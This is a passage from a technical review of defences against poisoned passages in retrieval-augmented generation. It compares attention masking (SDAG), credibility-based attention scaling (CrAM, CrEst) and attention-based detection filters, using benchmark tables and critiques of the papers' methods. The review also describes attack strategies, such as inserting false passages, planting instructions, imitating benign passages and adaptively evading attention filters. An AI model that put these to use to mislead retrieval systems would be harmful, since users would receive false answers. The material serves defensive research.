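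The table below shows the attention mask for a prompt with an instruction, two passages and a question. Each row gives what one part of the prompt can attend to, and a dash marks text that comes later.

| | Instruction | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | yes | – | – | – |
| Passage 1 | yes | yes | – | – |
| Passage 2 | yes | **blocked** | yes | – |
| Question | yes | yes | yes | yes |
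| Answer | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Only one cell differs from causal attention. Ten passages give 45 such cells. If the passages are equally long, these cells hold about nine-tenths of the links between passage tokens that causal attention would allow. In the mountain example, passages 5 to 10 can no longer attend to the Fuji passage, and the Fuji passage can no longer attend to passages 1 to 3.

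The block holds through all the layers. At each layer, a token's new hidden state depends only on the tokens it can attend to. A token in passage 5 can attend only to the instruction and the earlier part of passage 5, and the instruction's own tokens attend only to the instruction, so no content from passage 4 can reach passage 5, even indirectly. *KV Packet* (2026), a method for storing and reusing processed documents, relies on the same fact. Under a mask of this shape, the model computes the same states for a document as it would if it processed that document separately. A long poisoned passage can still push later passages further from the instruction.

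### The route that stays open

RobustRAG also processes passages separately, but it combines the results only after the model has produced an answer or token probabilities from each passage. SDAG combines information from the passages earlier, inside the model, when the question and answer tokens attend to all of them at once. It does not limit how much of that attention goes to any one passage.

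A small calculation shows the difference. Attention gives each token j a score s(j) and converts the scores into weights:

a(j) = exp(s(j)) / Σᵢ exp(s(i))

Suppose, for simplicity, that each passage is a single token. The six Everest passages score 2 each, and the three that don't answer the question score 0. If the Fuji passage also scores 2, it receives 14% of the weight. With a score of 5 it receives 76%, and with a score of 8 it receives 98%. SDAG doesn't change this calculation, because it restricts only what passage tokens can attend to. RobustRAG's decoding rule caps what each passage can add to a token's total, and its certificates depend on that cap. SDAG has no such cap, so the evidence for it is entirely experimental.

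Competition for the question's attention can do serious damage by itself. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports that a retrieval system lost most of its accuracy when given a few statements that competed with the evidence, but lost none when given thousands of neutral tokens. In the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy withstood a moderate loss of attention to the evidence, then dropped abruptly once the evidence received less than about 35% of the attention. The threshold differs between models. If this one applied to the mountain example, a score of 5 for the Fuji passage would be enough to cross it, since the six Everest passages would share only 23% of the attention.

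A planted instruction can also influence the answer directly, because the answer's tokens can attend to a command to write "Mount Fuji" even if the other passages cannot. Dekel and colleagues tested only false statements, so their results don't show how well SDAG defends against such commands.

*Heads of Security* (2026) does restrict this route. It trains a gate for each attention head (one of the parallel attention calculations in a layer), and the gates redistribute attention between trusted and untrusted tokens. This is meant to let a model reason about outside text without obeying instructions in it. The gates defend against commands more than against false facts, because all retrieved passages come from outside and the gates would treat the Everest passages and the Fuji passage alike.

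### A mask designed for other purposes

Researchers first kept passages apart to fit more text into a model. *Parallel Context Windows for Large Language Models* (2022) divided long inputs into windows that could not attend to each other, and let the task tokens attend to all of them. With three windows full of worked examples, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model gained an average of 7.1 percentage points on classification tasks with more than six classes. As *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) explains, the windows share the same position numbers, so the model cannot distinguish their order. SDAG changes only the attention mask and keeps the passages' positions.

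The next reason to stop passages from attending to each other was speed, because the work of attention grows with the square of the prompt's length. *SIFT* (2026) found that attention in MiniMax M2.5 took 11% of the processing time for a prompt of 8,000 tokens and 63% for one of 127,000 tokens. If passages don't attend to each other, a system can process each one in advance, store the result and reuse it for many questions. *Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling* (2024) does this for RAG and reports much shorter waits for the first token of the answer, with no loss of accuracy.

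Dekel and colleagues write that, as far as they know, they were the first to use such a mask against poisoned passages. The field still seems small. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) names two methods that defend a system by limiting interaction between retrieved documents, SDAG and MMA-RAGT. MMA-RAGT works in agents that handle images as well as text, and it isolates sources by trust.

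### One false passage among five or ten

The main experiments used 1,000 questions each from the Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA datasets. The models were Llama-8B, Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B. The retrievers were E5 and Contriever, which compare vectors, and BM25, which matches words. Each searched about 21 million 100-word passages from Wikipedia. For each question, GPT-4o invented a wrong answer and wrote five passages supporting it, following PoisonedRAG's method. The researchers put one of the five, chosen at random, into the retrieved set.

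These are the percentages for Llama-8B with E5.

| Questions | Passages | Correct: ordinary | Correct: SDAG | Attacker's answer: ordinary | Attacker's answer: SDAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 5 | 33 | 37 | 41 | 17 |
| Natural Questions | 10 | 35 | 37 | 36 | 10 |
| TriviaQA | 5 | 54 | 69 | 47 | 20 |
| TriviaQA | 10 | 57 | 74 | 41 | 11 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 15 | 23 | 68 | 41 |
| HotpotQA | 10 | 18 | 26 | 66 | 28 |

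The other models show the same pattern. On Natural Questions with E5 and five passages, SDAG cut the attack success rate from 50% to 25% for Qwen and from 55% to 26% for Mistral. Attacks succeeded more often when retrieval was weaker. With Contriever, Llama gave the attacker's answer on 54% of HotpotQA questions even with the mask, compared with 78% without it.

Adding benign passages helps SDAG more than it helps ordinary attention. When the number of retrieved passages grew from five to ten, the attack success rate against Llama on HotpotQA fell by 13 points with the mask and by two without it. The mask is much less effective when two or three passages are poisoned, unless a filter such as RAGDefender removes some of them first.

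The figures in the table may be too favourable. Two appendices report what appears to be the same test, with Llama, E5, five passages and Natural Questions, but give attack success rates of 25% and 27% with the mask instead of 17%. With 1,000 questions, chance should account for only two or three points of the difference. In the second appendix, the mask reduces the rate from 45% to 27%, or by two-fifths, compared with nearly three-fifths in the main results.

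The in-corpus test supports the same conclusion. The retriever can miss the poisoned passage in this test, so the attack should succeed no more often than in-set. That was true with ordinary attention, but not with SDAG. With SDAG, Llama gave the attacker's answer on 52% of HotpotQA questions in-corpus and 41% in-set, and on 22% of Natural Questions items in-corpus and 17% in-set. Differences in the poisoned passage's position in the prompt might explain part of this gap, but position made little difference to Llama's results in the test designed to measure its effect. SDAG reduced attack success in all these tests, but the size of the reduction is less certain than the main table suggests.

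### Why accuracy rises less

On Natural Questions with five passages, the attack success rate fell by 24 points but accuracy rose by only four, so when an attack was prevented, the model usually gave a different wrong answer, as it did on HotpotQA. Dekel and colleagues suggest that the model takes these wrong answers from a benign passage or from its parametric knowledge. Reducing the Fuji passage's influence cannot help much if none of the other four passages mentions Everest.

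TriviaQA fits this explanation. With five passages, accuracy on TriviaQA rose by 15 points, more than half as large as the fall in attack success. The model also answered these questions best under attack without a defence, so it probably had more correct information to use.

The scoring also understates the gain because it looks for the dataset's exact wording. When Dekel and colleagues had another language model, Phi-3-medium, judge the same kind of responses, SDAG raised accuracy on Natural Questions by eight points instead of four, from 40% to 48%, and on HotpotQA by 12 points instead of eight. Phi-3-medium also counted more attacks as successful than the exact-wording scoring did. On Natural Questions, the rate was 53% without the mask and 28% with it.

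Responses that name both the correct answer and the attacker's also affect the comparison. They were common when the reasoning model Qwen3-8B answered TriviaQA questions without a defence. SDAG lowered the attack success rate there from 81% to 44%, but accuracy rose only from 80% to 83%. Under this rule, a response that contains the correct answer already counts as correct, so removing the attacker's answer from it does not raise accuracy.

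### Where the harm comes from

Dekel and colleagues argue that causal attention lets poisoned passages damage the hidden states of benign ones. They compared answers from hidden states computed with and without attention between passages and found a small difference. This difference fits their argument, but interference among the benign passages could also explain it.

Another of their experiments better tests whether most of the harm came from benign passages attending to the poisoned one. If so, SDAG should help most when the poisoned passage comes first, where every benign passage can attend to it, and least when it comes last, where causal attention already stops them from doing so. The table shows how many percentage points SDAG took off the attack success rate for each position on Natural Questions with E5, averaged over the three models.

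| Passages | Poisoned passage first | Poisoned passage last |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 25 | 20 |

With five passages, the poisoned passage's position made no difference. With ten, SDAG helped more when the poisoned passage came first. That result depends heavily on Qwen, since Llama improved by 23 points in both positions. Damage to benign passages may explain part of the attack's success on longer lists, but it cannot explain the improvement when the poisoned passage is last.

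Something else in the attention between passages must therefore help the attacker. One possibility is that benign passages make each other's content less distinct, so each supports the correct answer more clearly when the model processes it separately. Another is that the poisoned passage benefits from attending to the benign ones. When the Fuji passage comes last, its hidden states can include information from the nine passages about high mountains before it, which may make it look more relevant to the question. A mask that blocked attention in only one direction at a time would help distinguish these explanations.

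In a different version of the paper, Dekel and colleagues found that when the dominant group of retrieved passages contained the correct answer, the model followed that group more often with SDAG than with ordinary attention. When the dominant group was poisoned, they found no significant difference between the two. This would fit the idea that separate processing helps benign passages support each other, although it doesn't show how.

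### Poison that resembles the benign passages

The attacker can also choose how closely the false passage resembles the others. RAG systems often show users the sources behind an answer, so an attacker may be able to see which passages to imitate. Dekel and colleagues simulated this by converting the passages into vectors, finding the centre of the benign ones, and picking whichever of the five false passages was closest to that centre or farthest from it. The attack success rates below are percentages for Natural Questions with E5 and five passages.

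| Model and attention | Random choice | Closest | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 41 | 42 | 39 |
| Llama, SDAG | 17 | 23 | 15 |
| Qwen, ordinary | 50 | 51 | 46 |
| Qwen, SDAG | 25 | 31 | 22 |
| Mistral, ordinary | 55 | 56 | 53 |
| Mistral, SDAG | 26 | 33 | 23 |

Choosing the poisoned passage closest to the benign ones gained the attacker one point against ordinary attention and six or seven against SDAG, though SDAG's mask still helps a great deal. The attacker had only five candidates, and GPT-4o had not written any of them to resemble the benign passages. An attacker who generated hundreds and kept the closest might gain more. PRA-RAG and *RAGSentinel* have a similar weakness, since both work best when poisoned text differs clearly from the rest.

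The researchers also split the questions by whether the poisoned passage was distant, meaning farther from the centre of the benign passages than any two benign passages were from each other. With Llama and E5, SDAG's attack success rate was 8% on questions with a distant poisoned passage and 16% on the rest, compared with 34% and 39% for ordinary attention. The lower rates on the distant set may partly reflect easier questions, since both systems were also more accurate on that set. A poisoned passage is more likely to count as distant when the benign passages are very alike, and similar benign passages may also agree more often on the answer.

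Two further attacks were adaptive. In one, the attacker saw the benign passages and could write the false one to rebut or incorporate their content. In the mountain example, the false passage might concede that many sources name Everest and then explain why they are wrong. In the other, the attacker saw SDAG's response and revised the passage. Under both attacks, SDAG had higher accuracy and lower attack success than ordinary attention, which has no defence. This shows that the mask remains useful, but not that the attacker gained nothing by adapting. Neither attack used the model's weights to search for text that draws the answer's attention, which is the obvious way to exploit SDAG because the answer can still attend to the poisoned passage.

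### Larger and reasoning models

The mask also helped a larger model. With five passages and ordinary attention, Llama-3-70B gave the attacker's answer on 39% of Natural Questions items, nearly as often as the 8-billion-parameter version. SDAG lowered this to 18%. With ten passages, it lowered the rate from 29% to 7% on Natural Questions, from 32% to 9% on TriviaQA and from 52% to 19% on HotpotQA.

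Accuracy changed little in most of these tests. It rose by one to three points with five passages. With ten, it rose from 74% to 80% on TriviaQA but fell from 47% to 46% on Natural Questions.

On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B showed some of the largest reductions of any model, from 84% to 44% with five passages and from 81% to 27% with ten. To save computation, the researchers stopped each response after 512 tokens and excluded questions on which the model was still reasoning, so the results cover only questions it could settle quickly. Conflicting passages might well lead to longer reasoning, and if so, the excluded questions would be among the most relevant.

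Llama-3-70B dates from 2024 and is the largest model in the study. The mask should work the same way on newer open-weight models, but these results don't show how much it would reduce attack success on them.

### What the mask costs without an attack

The attention between passages that SDAG blocks is sometimes useful. Suppose the question is "Who first climbed the highest mountain?" One passage names Everest as the highest mountain, and a later one describes its 1953 ascent by Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay. With causal attention, the later passage's hidden states can already include the fact that Everest is the highest mountain. With SDAG, the model can connect the two facts only when it processes the question and writes the answer.

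Dekel and colleagues take the improvement on HotpotQA, whose questions require connecting passages, as a sign that the model can still combine passages with the mask. That improvement was measured under attack, however, so the gain from resisting the poison may have outweighed a loss from missed connections. Without an attack, SDAG did reduce accuracy when the researchers applied it to models as they were.

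Research on faster RAG has found the same problem. *SemPIC* (2026) reports that answer quality can collapse when a system joins separately processed documents, because each document's states do not reflect the documents before it. *SIFT* reports poor accuracy when a system reuses stored documents and skips attention between them. Corallo and Papotti point out that putting the stored states side by side does not restore the missing connections between documents. *Revisiting Parallel Context Windows* (2023) associates the older window method with worse chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps.

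Part of the trouble is that these models were trained with ordinary attention and never had to answer from passages processed separately. Further training can correct this. *SemPIC* trains only the component that prepares the stored documents and leaves the answering model unchanged. Across three models and four tasks, its answers were nearly as good as when everything was processed together. Dekel and colleagues instead briefly fine-tuned the answering model with the mask in place. Without an attack, SDAG had been less accurate than ordinary RAG, but this fine-tuning made it more accurate.

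The comparison favours SDAG because only SDAG was fine-tuned. Some of the improvement may come from extra practice at answering questions, which would probably have helped the ordinary model too. The researchers also report no attacks on the fine-tuned version, so the published results for resistance to attack and full clean accuracy come from different versions of SDAG. Fine-tuning teaches the model to make better use of separately processed passages through the question and answer tokens, which is also how a poisoned passage reaches the answer.

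## Can attention weights expose or weaken a poisoned passage?

The mask that Dekel and colleagues put between passages still lets the Fuji passage influence the answer directly. Two kinds of method target this direct influence. Scaling methods take a credibility score for each passage and reduce attention to passages with low scores. Detection methods, which have no such scores, measure how much attention each passage received while the model wrote its answer and remove a passage that received far more than the rest.

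### Scaling attention by credibility

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, describe a scaling method whose name stands for credibility-aware attention modification. It needs a credibility score for each passage, from whatever source the designer trusts, and it doesn't retrain the model. The system first stretches the scores so that they run from 0 to 1:

normalised score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

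Every token in a passage takes that passage's normalised score, and tokens in the instruction and the question take 1. In selected attention heads, the system then multiplies each attention weight by the score of the token it applies to. It divides the results by their total so that they add up to one again. If s(j) is the normalised score of token j, the new weight is

a*(i,j) = a(i,j)·s(j) / (a(i,1)·s(1) + … + a(i,i)·s(i))

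Suppose the prompt contains four Everest passages, each with a credibility score of 10, and the Fuji passage, with a score of 1. The normalised score is (10 − 1)/(10 − 1) = 1 for each Everest passage and (1 − 1)/(10 − 1) = 0 for the Fuji passage. The table shows the rest of the calculation for one answer token, using invented attention weights.

| Part of the prompt | Weight before | Normalised score | Product | Weight after |
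|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.625 |
| Four Everest passages | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.375 |
| Fuji passage | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Fuji passage loses all its weight in this head. The system makes the same change for tokens inside the passages, which also blocks the indirect route in the selected heads.

Suppose that all five passages are sound, and a careful judge gives them 9, 9, 9, 9 and 8. The normalised scores are (9 − 8)/(9 − 8) = 1 for the first four and (8 − 8)/(9 − 8) = 0 for the last, as before. The formula keeps only the relative spacing of the scores, so the lowest-scored passage always gets zero weight in the selected heads, even when it is true and nobody is attacking. Dividing every score by 10 would avoid this, but a false passage that scored 6 would then keep much of its influence. If all the scores are equal, the formula divides zero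 by zero, so an implementation needs a separate rule.

### Choosing the heads

Llama3-8B has 1,024 attention heads, and a passage with zero weight in some of them can still affect the answer through the others. Deng and colleagues choose the heads by experiment. They take a question with one false passage, several true ones and the wrong answer that the false passage supports. They measure the probability P₀ that the model gives the wrong answer, set the false passage's weight to zero in a single head, and measure the probability again as P₁. The effect of the head is

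effect = P₀ − P₁

They average this effect over 100 questions, rank the heads, and use another 100 questions to decide how many of the top-ranked heads to change. Most heads have an effect close to zero. In some heads the effect is negative, so hiding the false passage there makes the wrong answer more likely.

When the researchers changed every head instead, accuracy fell for all three models they tested. The fall was largest for Llama3-8B, from 36.9% to 22.4% on Natural Questions. They take this as proof that the choice of heads matters, but the size of the drop is puzzling because setting a passage's weight to zero in every head should be almost the same as deleting it, and Llama3-8B scored 33.1% without the false passage. The other two models did behave roughly as if it had been deleted. The researchers don't explain whether the difference comes from Llama3-8B itself or from the implementation.

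### Results with perfect and imperfect scores

The main tests used 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. Each prompt contained four Wikipedia passages and one false news article written by GPT-3.5. With ideal scores, every Wikipedia passage got 10 and the false article got 1. In the more realistic test, GPT-3.5 rated each passage from 0 to 10 using its own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference. "Exclusion" means deleting passages whose score falls below a threshold.

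| Model and questions | No false article | False article, no defence | CrAM, ideal scores | Exclusion, GPT scores | CrAM, GPT scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B, Natural Questions | 27.6 | 10.5 | 29.1 | 21.6 | 23.1 |
| Llama2-13B, Natural Questions | 28.9 | 11.9 | 33.6 | 23.7 | 25.1 |
| Llama3-8B, Natural Questions | 33.1 | 16.0 | 36.9 | 26.6 | 30.7 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, TriviaQA | 55.3 | 25.0 | 52.9 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
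| Llama2-13B, TriviaQA | 62.5 | 28.0 | 59.9 | 54.4 | 56.2 |
| Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | 64.3 | 36.8 | 64.4 | 57.7 | 62.2 |

With ideal scores, CrAM recovers nearly all the accuracy lost to the false article. On Natural Questions it even does better than the same model without the false article, because many of the false articles mention the correct answer. GPT-3.5 had been told to argue for the wrong answer "rather than" the correct one, so it often named the correct answer to deny it. When Deng and colleagues blanked out those mentions, CrAM's results ranged from 4.6 points below to 1.0 point above those of the model without the false article.

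A designer with perfect scores would not need CrAM, since deleting the false article gives the results in that column. CrAM is more useful when scores are unreliable, because a sound passage that the judge underrates keeps some influence through the unselected heads, whereas exclusion removes it completely. With GPT-3.5's scores, CrAM beat exclusion in all six rows, though only by 1.4 to 4.5 points. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) later found in *ReliableRAG* that CrAM did worse than exclusion in most of their tests with model-generated scores.

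The quality of the scores matters more than how the system applies them. On Natural Questions, CrAM did 6.0 to 8.5 points worse with GPT-3.5's scores than with ideal ones, a larger gap than its lead over exclusion. When Deng and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of true and false passages, a random true passage outscored a random false one about 80% of the time, counting ties as half. If ties are rare and the scores are independent, the chance that one false passage scores below all four true ones is between 41% (0.8⁴) and 80%. When a true passage scores lowest instead, CrAM gives it zero weight and leaves the false one some attention.

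### Where the scores could come from

The easiest way to score passages is to ask a language model to rate them, but newer models don't seem to be much better at this. *Beyond Belief* (2026) had three models, including GPT-OSS-20B, rate genuine and machine-generated texts on a seven-point scale. The genuine texts scored only 0.38 to 0.62 points higher on average, and the generated texts still averaged above the midpoint. Some of the generated texts may have been accurate, so the small gap doesn't directly measure how well the models detect falsehoods. A model that rates from memory also lacks the knowledge to judge passages about last week's news, and retrieval is most useful for questions about such recent events.

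Scores can instead reflect where a passage came from. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, label each passage as high, medium or low in credibility. They start from its relevance R, on a scale of 1 to 3, and lower it for age. Then they take the smaller of the result and the reliability S of the source:

credibility = min( max(R − ⌊age / threshold⌋, 1), S )

A highly relevant page slightly older than the threshold drops from 3 to 2, or to 1 if its source is also unreliable. The system writes these labels into the prompt and does not change the attention weights. Pan and colleagues found that most of the models they tested used the labels poorly without fine-tuning, so the team fine-tuned models on about 15,000 examples with answers that explained which passages to trust.

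The hardest test is a news quiz with four options, in which half to three-quarters of the articles are fake. Mistral-7B answered 20% of questions correctly without labels, 32% with them, and 61% after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, adding labels lowered LLaMA-2-70B's score from 43% to 28%. A vote among passages would fail here, but this approach doesn't need most articles to be genuine because one article from a trusted source can outweigh three fakes.

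It needs accurate labels. In the quiz, the researchers knew which articles were fake and marked their sources as unreliable. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which uses similar ratings to reorder search results, warns that an attacker who knows about the ratings could give misleading content a trusted label. A system would offer little protection if it read the source from a field the publisher fills in. Checking the web domain instead would make it harder to fool.

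A third source of scores is agreement among the passages. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, convert each passage to a vector and estimate how far it lies from an imagined true passage that nobody has seen. If δᵢⱼ is the expected squared distance between passages i and j, the estimate for passage i, using any two others j and k, is

eᵢ = (δᵢⱼ + δᵢₖ − δⱼₖ) / 2

and its credibility is 1/eᵢ. Suppose two Everest passages are 0.2 apart and each is 0.5 from the Fuji passage. The estimate is (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4 for Fuji and (0.2 + 0.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.1 for each Everest passage, so the credibility scores are 2.5 and 10. The system averages the scores from several embedding models and multiplies the attention weights by the result, much as CrAM does.

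In tests on ordinary search results with no attacker, this scaling raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 43.0% to 48.4% on HotpotQA, but by less than two points on three other short-answer datasets. Putting the scores in the prompt and combining several answers worked better on all four. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that unreliable passages score higher than reliable ones when they make up more than half of the total. Like PRA-RAG, the method is also weak against false passages that closely copy true ones.

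Jiang and colleagues think that scoring whole passages is too coarse. Their system splits each passage into short facts, such as "Everest – is – the highest mountain", and has a language model score each fact. A passage with one false sentence can still contribute its true ones. However, the system still depends on how accurately the language model scores the facts. With Llama3-8B on HotpotQA, it answered 53% of questions correctly with ideal scores and 40% with model-generated ones.

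### Other ways to steer attention

*Memory Helps, but Confabulation Misleads* (2025) applies CrAM's way of choosing heads to a model that describes live video with the help of its own earlier descriptions, reducing attention to those it probably made up. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of RAG security, lists a related method that strengthens attention to relevant passages across the model's layers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) proposes training models with a penalty for attention to irrelevant passages. The last two methods rely on relevance, which is a poor guide to whether a passage is poisoned. The Fuji passage, for example, is highly relevant to a question about the highest mountain.

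None of these methods sets a fixed cap on the share of attention one passage can receive. Such a cap would resemble the one in RobustRAG's decoding rule, but it would not allow the same kind of proof, because the poisoned passage also determines the content of the vectors that the attention weights multiply. The result also passes through dozens more layers, where a small change can grow.

### Detecting a passage with too much attention

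The Attention-Variance Filter, by Choudhary and colleagues, needs no credibility scores. It assumes that a single poisoned passage can override nine benign ones only if it has an unusually large influence, and that this influence should be visible in the attention weights.

The filter averages the weights over all heads and layers. For each passage, it adds up the weights that the tokens of the response gave to the tokens of that passage. The normalised passage attention score is the passage's share of the total, in percent:

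score of passage t = 100 × (attention to passage t) / (attention to all passages)

Longer passages can collect more attention just because they have more tokens. The filter can therefore count only the 5 or 10 most attended tokens in each passage, though it can also sum over all tokens.

Filtering starts by sorting the passages by their attention, because models tend to attend more to text near the end of the prompt. The system then repeats these steps:

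1. Compute each remaining passage's score and the variance of the scores.
2. If the variance is 26.2 or less, stop and answer from the remaining passages.
3. Otherwise, remove the passage with the highest score.

It also stops once it has removed as many passages as the designer assumes an attacker could have planted. With ten passages and one assumed to be poisoned, it removes at most one. The threshold of 26.2 is the average variance plus one standard deviation, measured on clean RealtimeQA searches with Llama 2. Choudhary and colleagues used it for all their models and datasets.

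### What it takes to cross the threshold

Suppose there are ten passages, one with a score of x and nine with equal shares of the rest. The average score is 10, so the first passage deviates by x − 10 and each of the others by (x − 10)/9 in the opposite direction. The variance is

[(x − 10)² + 9 × ((x − 10)/9)²] / 10 = (x − 10)² / 9

Setting this equal to 26.2 gives x − 10 = 15.4. The filter therefore removes a passage only once it holds about 25% of the attention, three times as much as each of the other nine. It would keep a poisoned passage that succeeds with 20%.

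At the same threshold, the critical share changes with the number of passages. For k passages, the variance is (x − 100/k)²/(k − 1), so the critical share is about 30% with five passages and 38% with 50. With 50 passages, one could receive 15 times an equal share without triggering the filter. A designer who changes the number of passages should estimate a new threshold.

Attention can also be uneven for harmless reasons. In the mountain example, three of the ten passages don't answer the question. If those three get 2% of the attention each and the other seven share the rest equally, each of the seven gets 13.4%. The variance is then 27.4, which is above the threshold even though no single passage stands out. The filter would remove whichever of the seven got slightly more attention than the others, and six of the seven are about Everest.

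### How often it finds the poison

Choudhary and colleagues emphasise a detection rate of 0.78. It comes from a game in which the defender receives two lists of passages for the same question, one clean and one poisoned, and picks the list with the higher variance. Guessing would be right half the time. The rate covers only attacks that succeeded against an undefended model, and it ranged from 0.41, for false statements on Natural Questions, to 0.99 in other settings.

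A deployed system has only one list, so two other measurements are more useful to a designer. In tests with Mistral-7B and Llama 2, the filter removed the poisoned passage in 86% of successful attacks on average. It also removed a passage from 24% of clean lists, and from 36% of the clean lists for Natural Questions.

These rates make the filter unsuitable as an alarm. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 lists contain a successful attack. The filter would remove the poisoned passage from 86 of them and a benign passage from about 2,400 clean lists. Fewer than one removal in 25 would be due to an attack, and nobody could investigate every removal. The rates are acceptable if the filter removes passages without raising an alert, since losing one of ten benign passages usually does little harm.

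*When Context Bites* instead uses a classifier, D-SCAN, that flags whole lists of passages. It divides the attention to each passage by the passage's length, converts the results into shares, and computes their entropy. Entropy is highest when all passages have equal shares and falls when a few dominate. A linear classifier combines the entropy with other statistics of the attention weights. With two of five passages poisoned and ten sampled answers per question, it ranked a random poisoned case above a random clean one 83% to 93% of the time on three multi-hop datasets. With a single answer per question, the range fell to 80% to 88%. The training and test data both used PoisonedRAG attacks, so the results don't show whether the classifier would detect other kinds of attack.

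### Results against existing attacks

Choudhary and colleagues tested the filter on 100 questions per dataset, with one poisoned passage placed at random among ten Google results. Each table cell gives the attack success rate in percent, first without the filter and then with the filter counting all tokens in each passage.

| Model | RealtimeQA, instruction | RealtimeQA, false statement | Natural Questions, instruction | Natural Questions, false statement |
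|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27 → 2 | 23 → 9 | 25 → 6 | 9 → 4 |
| Llama 2 | 88 → 5 | 17 → 7 | 73 → 9 | 6 → 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 → 3 | 29 → 6 | 22 → 5 | 11 → 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 50 → 10 | 17 → 9 | 33 → 19 | 7 → 5 |
| GPT-4o | 33 → 7 | 27 → 9 | 33 → 11 | 5 → 2 |

The attack success rate fell in every setting tested. Accuracy improved most where the attack had done the most damage. For example, Llama 2's accuracy on RealtimeQA under planted instructions rose from 6% to 60%. Where the attack rarely worked, the filter could reduce accuracy overall, as it did for Llama 2 on Natural Questions under false statements, where accuracy fell from 57% to 52%.

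The filter's success can depend on how many tokens it counts. When the passages came from Wikipedia instead of Google, planted instructions succeeded against Llama 2 on 90% of HotpotQA questions. Counting all tokens reduced this to 44%, but counting only the top ten reduced it to 10%. A short instruction probably collects less attention in total than a long article, even if a few of its words get a great deal. Counting all tokens worked better on multiple-choice questions under the single-passage attack by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, where it cut the attack's success rate against Llama 2 from 52% to 19%, while counting the top five cut it only to 40%. The defender has to fix this setting before seeing the poisoned passage, whose length and wording the attacker chooses.

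The filter also works with aggregation. Removing the suspicious passage and then counting keywords across the remaining answers lowered the average attack success rate to 1.2%.

### Attackers who know about the filter

Choudhary and colleagues also built adaptive attacks, which aim to produce the wrong answer without drawing conspicuously high attention weights. They gave the attacker the model, the question and the exact benign passages, and tested two models on 20 questions from each of three datasets. The attacks succeeded on 10% to 35% of questions, depending on the setting, and averaged 22%. The average attack time per question ranged from under two hours to more than five, and one set of 20 questions occupied an H100 processor for over four days.

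The researchers describe this as an extreme limit and not a practical threat. They are right that access is an obstacle, since search results change and an attacker can rarely know all nine of the other passages. But needing five hours of computing would deter someone who wants to corrupt thousands of answers more than someone who wants one particular question to return a fraudulent phone number.

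The paper also says that the adaptive success rates remain below those of an undefended system, but its figures don't establish this. On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, the adaptive attacks succeeded on 25% and 35% of questions, while ordinary false statements succeeded on only 9% without a defence. The two samples aren't comparable, because the researchers favoured questions on which an existing attack had worked. The 35% rate represents seven successes in 20 questions, so the true rate could easily be 20% or 50%.

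Others have since found stronger attacks. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report success rates of 60% to 75% against the filter when two of ten passages are poisoned.

### Does attention measure influence?

Choudhary and colleagues call attention a lightweight proxy and claim only that attacks designed without regard to it tend to leave a trace in the attention weights.

A high attention weight can mislead, because a token adds little if its vector is small or irrelevant to the answer. Averaging the weights is also a problem. CrAM's experiments found that most heads have almost no effect on whether the model repeats a false claim, yet the filter counts all heads equally. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) increased just two of the 33,264 attention weights in GPT-2, and three of 270,848 in a larger model. This was enough to make the models favor the fact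 learned in training over a competing answer in half of the cases. An average over every head and layer could easily hide a change of that size.

GPT-4o's attention weights are not public, so the researchers computed the scores with Mistral-7B, and the filter still worked. Mistral's attention weights can't show what happened inside GPT-4o, so the scores must reflect something about the text that affects both models, most likely that the poisoned passage contains words from the attacker's answer and the benign passages don't. D-SCAN's results fit this explanation, because it also detects poisoned passages that attract attention but fail to change the answer.

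This suggests that the score may instead measure how few passages share the words of the response. If the model answers "Everest", the six passages containing that word divide the attention, but if it answers "Fuji", one passage gets nearly all of it. The filter would then be another test of agreement, carried out within a single prompt, with the same weakness as the others.

*RAGuard* (2026) measures influence more directly. It generates an answer from all the passages, then generates it again with each passage left out in turn. If the original answer was wrong, leaving out the Fuji passage would correct it to "Everest", while leaving out one Everest passage would not change it. With ten passages, the model must generate 11 answers instead of one, but the result doesn't depend on how the model distributes its attention.

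### When the correct passage stands alone

Even a perfect measure of influence would not separate false passages from true ones. Suppose a search returns ten benign passages and only one answers the question. The model should rely on that passage, which might receive 40% of the attention while the others receive 6.7% each. The variance is (40 − 10)²/9 = 100, almost four times the threshold, so the filter removes the only useful passage. *RAGuard*'s test would flag the same passage, because removing it changes the answer.

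Choudhary and colleagues rule this case out by assumption. They require the benign passages to agree on the correct answer and at least two of them to support it, so that one remains if the filter removes the other. They also assume that poisoned passages are a minority, that the defender can obtain attention weights from the model or a substitute, and that the attacker wants a particular answer rather than, say, a change of style. The need for two supporting passages is probably the hardest to meet. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that supporting passages are often scarce. Recent or obscure facts may have only one.

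If one passage names Everest, another names Fuji and the other eight contain nothing useful, the filter removes whichever of the two drew more attention. The researchers accept that no defence of this kind can resolve such a conflict without outside information. That information could be, for example, a reliable label for the source, of the kind Pan and colleagues train models to use.

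## How do the defences compare in the same tests?

Most of the results so far come from papers that each tested their own method on their own questions. Comparing an attack success rate of 5% in one paper with 9% in another therefore doesn't show which defence is better. A few teams have run several defences against the same attacks, which allows a fairer comparison.

### Seven systems against three attacks

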